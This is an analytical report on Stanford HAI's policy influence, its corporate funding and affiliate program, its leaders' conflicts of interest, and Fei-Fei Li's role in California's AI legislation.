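HAI's strongest claim to have influenced national policy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program to give researchers computing power and data. HAI proposed it in 2019 as a national research cloud. It argued that universities could no longer afford to study the most advanced AI, so companies would increasingly decide which questions anyone could investigate.

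Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) show in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* how universities have fallen behind companies in AI. Universities produced more notable AI models than companies until 2014, but in 2023 companies produced 51 and universities 15. Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available for AI, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Academics with access to such chips typically had one to eight.

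The model counts came from the AI Index, which HAI presents as neutral data but also uses to argue for public spending that would benefit universities, including Stanford. HAI therefore has an interest in the result, much as the Korean ministry did in its own count. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the gap is so large that a few missing models would not change the conclusion.

Universities and large technology companies backed the proposal, and Congress created a task force, which included Li, to plan the program. HAI published a blueprint in 2021, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024. In their brief that December, Klyman and colleagues called the pilot "an excellent start" but argued that it needed far more money. They urged support for the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the resource in law. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Anna Eshoo,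 had given the keynote at an HAI seminar on public sector AI in October 2023.

HAI says that it "led efforts with top universities and lawmakers" to create the resource. The order of events supports this claim, and Li's seat on the task force gave HAI a direct part in the planning. Still, the proposal had so many powerful backers that it might have succeeded without HAI's leadership.

The government can give researchers computing power by building its own machines or by renting time from commercial clouds, the largest of which belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The main objection, raised in 2021 by critics including the AI Now Institute, is that a program meant to reduce the dominance of large technology companies could end up paying them and making academics more dependent on their systems.

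HAI's own blueprint partly supported the critics. It found that renting from a commercial cloud would cost considerably more than running a public machine if researchers used it heavily. Renting is faster, though, because the machines already exist, while a government supercomputer takes years to plan and build.

In 2024 Klyman and colleagues still supported both partnerships with companies and public investment. They wanted partnerships to give academics access to companies' computers and data, but warned that discounted computing time would not make up for a lack of machines that universities control. As a model for public investment, they cited Switzerland's national supercomputing center, which they credited with making more than 10,000 H100 GPUs available to academics.

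## Do HAI's corporate and political ties compromise its independence?

HAI raises a good deal of its money from AI companies and from people who invest in them, though its founders point out that universities, unlike companies, don't answer to shareholders. Some of HAI's leaders have clear conflicts of interest. Company money has influenced which projects some Stanford researchers take on, but there is much less evidence that it has changed their conclusions.

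### Where the money comes from

Stanford HAI reported income of $36.2 million for the fiscal year in its 2025 annual report. Of this, $30.3 million (83.5%) was "gifts and other income". Another $4.6 million came from the endowment and $1.4 million from sponsored research, which outside bodies pay for under contract. The accounts don't separate corporate gifts from individual ones or show where companies' membership fees are counted, though "gifts and other income" is the only category that seems to fit.

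Elsewhere in the report, HAI says its industry programs secured $22 million that year. If HAI received all of it within the year, companies provided about three-fifths of its income. But "secured" could include pledges for later years or money that went to other parts of Stanford, so the share may be much lower.

Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) shows a similar pattern a year earlier, with gifts and other income making up $31.9 million of $39.1 million. Sponsored research, which would normally include federal grants, then fell by half. The federal government therefore has little direct influence over HAI's budget.

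Some individual donors also have a stake in the industry. Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, and his wife, Michelle Yee, fund HAI's largest grants. The Hoffman-Yee program accounted for $3 million of the $5.7 million in research grants that HAI reported for fiscal 2025. Hoffman chaired HAI's advisory council when the institute opened and still held the post in 2024. Google and Microsoft have donated computing time on their commercial clouds, and HAI distributed $1.8 million worth to researchers in 2023–24.

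### What companies get for their membership

Stanford HAI's *Industry* describes three levels at which companies can join HAI's affiliate program. The two higher levels include a "wallet", a sum that the company can direct toward research.

| Level | Annual fee | Wallet | Main research benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | $1 million | $550,000 | Projects with particular professors that match the company's priorities |
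| Impact | $350,000 | $200,000 | Support for broader research themes |
| Ecosystem | $75,000 | None | Conferences, seminars and startup events |

Companies that pay Stanford HAI $1 million for membership can now direct 55% of that fee through the wallet, up from 40% ($400,000) in 2022.

HAI has also sold a much larger package. Its *HAI Founding Members Program* describes a three-year membership at $5 million a year, which includes an annual wallet of $1.155 million and membership in both SAIL and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Companies could use the wallet to work with professors on their "biggest R&D challenges", send their own researchers to Stanford, or have an employee mentor a doctoral student. In a fuller version of the flyer, HAI promises "a measurable return on contribution", and a Wells Fargo executive says the program helped the bank adjust its new products to the market.

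SAIL's affiliate program gives companies less control. Members pay $250,000 a year in unrestricted support, according to the lab. They can give more and ask for the extra money to go to a particular topic or professor, but the program's director decides how to spend it. The lab must share the results with all members and the public. One version of the lab's membership list includes Google, Accenture and McKinsey, while another has only the health services company Evernorth and the IT firm UST Global.

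The lab's integration into HAI in 2025 had a commercial side. HAI says in its 2024–25 annual report that it "integrated three new members" through its collaboration with SAIL, but does not name them. HAI also started an affiliate program on making AI systems more efficient, with IBM and the venture capital firm Felicis as members.

University rules limit what any of these companies can buy. According to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019), affiliates can't get special rights to intellectual property or a commitment to a specific work plan, and professors are free to choose their topics and methods. Similarly, under Stanford University's *Gift Acceptance and Processing*, donors can restrict a gift to a specific purpose but can't demand "deliverables" in return.

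These rules protect researchers' results better than their choice of questions. In Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), Etchemendy wrote that "no outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination." HAI now tells companies that Strategic members "help shape the problems" its researchers study. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, even though helping to shape an agenda is different from setting it.

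HAI's projects show some corporate influence. Its affiliate program supported a paper on statistical arbitrage, a way of trading on price differences between related securities. An earlier industry collaboration added financial tests to HELM, CRFM's system for comparing AI models. Etchemendy wrote in 2019 that HAI funds only applications that aim, "directly or indirectly", to enhance human well-being. A better trading method meets that standard only if it is interpreted very broadly. The affiliate program also supported research on how people and AI agents can work together, which fits HAI's mission much better.

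### Advisers, fellows and former officials

When HAI opened, its advisory council came overwhelmingly from business. Adams lists all 17 members with their employers.

| Employer in March 2019 | Members |
|---|---|
| Investment firms | 8 |
| Google, Alphabet or Microsoft | 4 |
| Other companies | 3 |
| Nonprofit organizations | 1 |
| Stanford | 1 |

Fifteen of the 17 therefore worked for companies or investment firms, and none worked for a labor union, a consumer group or a civil rights organization. HAI's first distinguished fellows were more varied. Adams lists seven of the 19 under companies, and at least one more, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both Google and the University of Toronto. The others included Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of privacy, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about uncontrolled AI.

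The employer list also understates the council's ties to Google. The one member from Stanford, Hennessy, had become chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, a year earlier (Vanian, 2018, *Alphabet Names John L. Hennessy As Executive Chairman*). He still held the position in April 2026, when he signed Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). He now co-chairs HAI's advisory council with Li, but Stanford HAI's *About* gives only his Stanford posts. Because HAI studies Alphabet and has received money from it, HAI should mention his chairmanship of the company wherever it lists him.

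The council advises HAI, and nothing suggests that it approves individual studies. But it could still influence which subjects HAI's leaders consider important and which donors they meet.

HAI has political ties to both parties. Its visiting fellows in 2024 included Susan Rice, formerly President Biden's domestic policy adviser, and Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer in the first Trump administration. Kratsios was also a managing director of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and later became President Trump's science adviser. Rob Reich, an HAI senior fellow, took leave in 2024 to advise the federal government's AI Safety Institute.

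These appointments make HAI look bipartisan, but not politically neutral. Stanford HAI's *Values* promises that the institute will stay out of electoral politics and says it "does not engage in advocacy", though its researchers may defend policies as individuals. But in its 2024 report, HAI said it had "envisioned and championed" the CREATE AI Act, the bill to make the national research computing program permanent. Championing a bill is advocacy, even when the bill is good and both parties support it.

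### The Tech Transparency Project's review

In February 2024 Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, invited 22 academics to a private discussion of AI because he wanted to hear from independent experts instead of technology executives. *Ro Khanna’s AI Academic Roundtable Stacked with Big Tech-Connected Scholars*, published that May by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that 15 of the 22 academics had ties to large technology companies.

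Four of the 15 were at HAI. Li had been a chief scientist at Google. Andrew Ng had co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep learning team. Erik Brynjolfsson runs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which had received money from Google, its DeepMind division and the investment fund of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The group listed only HAI positions for Reich.

The review also cited an email that Li wrote while at Google about Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to which many of the company's employees objected. Li warned colleagues to avoid mentioning AI "at ALL COSTS" when they discussed the contract, because the subject would be "red meat to the media". *The New York Times* published the exchange in 2018, before HAI opened. The email shows a Google executive trying to protect the company from bad publicity, which was part of her job. It is a fair reason to ask how she would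 treat Google afterward, but it does not show that she remained as loyal to the company at HAI.

Reich was one of the few to respond to the group. He pointed to HAI's fundraising policy, under which the institute refuses donations or conditions that "might compromise the independence, accuracy, or autonomy of our work". The policy addresses the crudest kind of influence, in which a donor demands a particular result, but it can't prevent researchers from avoiding subjects that might upset a donor, because they can do that without the donor imposing any condition.

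The group defined a tie very broadly, counting people who had worked for a technology company, taken its money or merely belonged to an organization that had. This included a leader of the AI Now Institute, even though AI Now had stopped taking such money and become a prominent critic of the industry. The group acknowledged that many of the academics were respected experts and that some had criticized large technology companies. Its strongest complaint was that Khanna had presented the guests as an alternative to the industry without disclosing these ties.

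### How funding could affect research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, makes the best-known general argument about this kind of funding. It compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for academic research for decades, and argues that both used funding to look responsible, gain influence at universities, steer scientists' research questions and find sympathetic academics.

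According to this argument, a company can influence the field without asking anyone to lie, by supporting scholars who already believe, for instance, that better engineering will solve AI's problems. Those scholars can then hire more students, publish more papers and become the experts whom governments consult, while scholars who would restrict the technology have fewer resources.

Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer science professors at four universities, including Stanford. Among the AI researchers whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They relied on public information and counted support from any stage of a career, so a professor with one old fellowship could count the same as one whose lab depended on Google. They also didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. Their data show that companies have many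 opportunities to influence AI research, but don't measure how often they succeed.

Some people at Stanford shared the concern. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, told The Stanford Daily in 2019 that studies with company sponsors were three times as likely to favor industry. The figure came from a German doctor's paper and may not hold for AI. Ioannidis opposed banning affiliate programs and wanted clear rules instead. The article covered Stanford's affiliate programs, including SAIL's, but did not mention HAI. The newspaper contacted 18 SAIL professors about the lab's program. None commented on it, and some didn't know it existed.

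Li had recently warned that "the line between industry-sponsored and academic research has blurred a lot" and called for a consistent framework to govern corporate sponsorship. HAI's leaders have evidently understood the problem for years while expanding its industry programs.

### Grading the donors

CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index is some of the best evidence of HAI's independence. It scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, such as the training data, the computing power used and how people use the finished product.

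In the first edition, in October 2023, HAI was willing to embarrass one of its own supporters in public. Google scored 40, and the highest scorer, Meta, got only 54. HAI publicized the results as exposing "an alarming lack of transparency". The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

IBM came first in the 2025 index with 95 points, shortly after joining HAI's new affiliate program. The researchers publish their criteria and the reasons for each score, so rivals who suspect a favor can check whether IBM really disclosed what it got credit for. The index is still a fairly weak test of HAI's independence, because a low score embarrasses a company but does much less damage than a law that makes it pay for the harm its models cause.

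### Li and California's AI laws

California considered such a law in 2024, Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm.

Li opposed the bill in *Fortune* that August. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and discourage companies from releasing models openly. She wrote that the bill would hurt universities, the public sector and "little tech". Many academics study and adapt models that companies release, and they would lose access if companies stopped releasing them. Her argument therefore applies to universities even if, as supporters could answer, none of them spends $100 million on training a model.

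Li also had a business interest as a co-founder of World Labs, a startup that builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. In September 2024 the company announced that it had raised $230 million. One of its lead investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill and promoted the phrase "little tech". Hoffman, Schmidt and Google's Jeff Dean, all members of HAI's original advisory council, had also invested. Hinton had invested too but publicly supported the bill, so a stake in World Labs didn't determine a person's view of the bill.

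Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month. He asked Li to help lead a group that would advise the state on what to do instead, with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. HAI describes their June 2025 report as "a reference point" in the debates that led to Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed that September.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | June 2025 report | SB 53 (law) |
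|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Required | Recommended | Required |
| Outside checks on safety | Annual audits required | Encouraged, with legal protection for outside researchers | Companies must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not recommended | Not required |

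Large AI companies got part of what they wanted. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, and the report did not revive its shutdown requirement or its approach to liability. But many in the industry had wanted no state law, and the report gave legislators reasons to pass one. Technology trade groups opposed SB 53, the law that eventually passed, while Anthropic endorsed it. The report went further on outside checks than SB 53 did.

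The report's recommendations also resemble what CRFM researchers already supported. These researchers had graded companies on transparency since 2023, and in 2024 they proposed legal protection for outsiders who test AI models. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on both projects, was a lead writer of the California report. This earlier work is a simpler explanation for most of the report's contents than pressure from Li's investors.

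Li's conflict of interest is documented. She ran an AI company while advising the state on how to regulate AI companies, and one of her main investors had fought the earlier bill. No evidence has emerged that this changed her conclusions, such as a sudden change of position after the investment or a draft recommendation that she removed. Her concern for academic access to AI goes back at least to HAI's 2019 proposal for a national research cloud, well before World Labs existed. But her investors' interests and her long-held views both favored opposing SB 1047, so one cannot tell from her opposition alone which mattered more.
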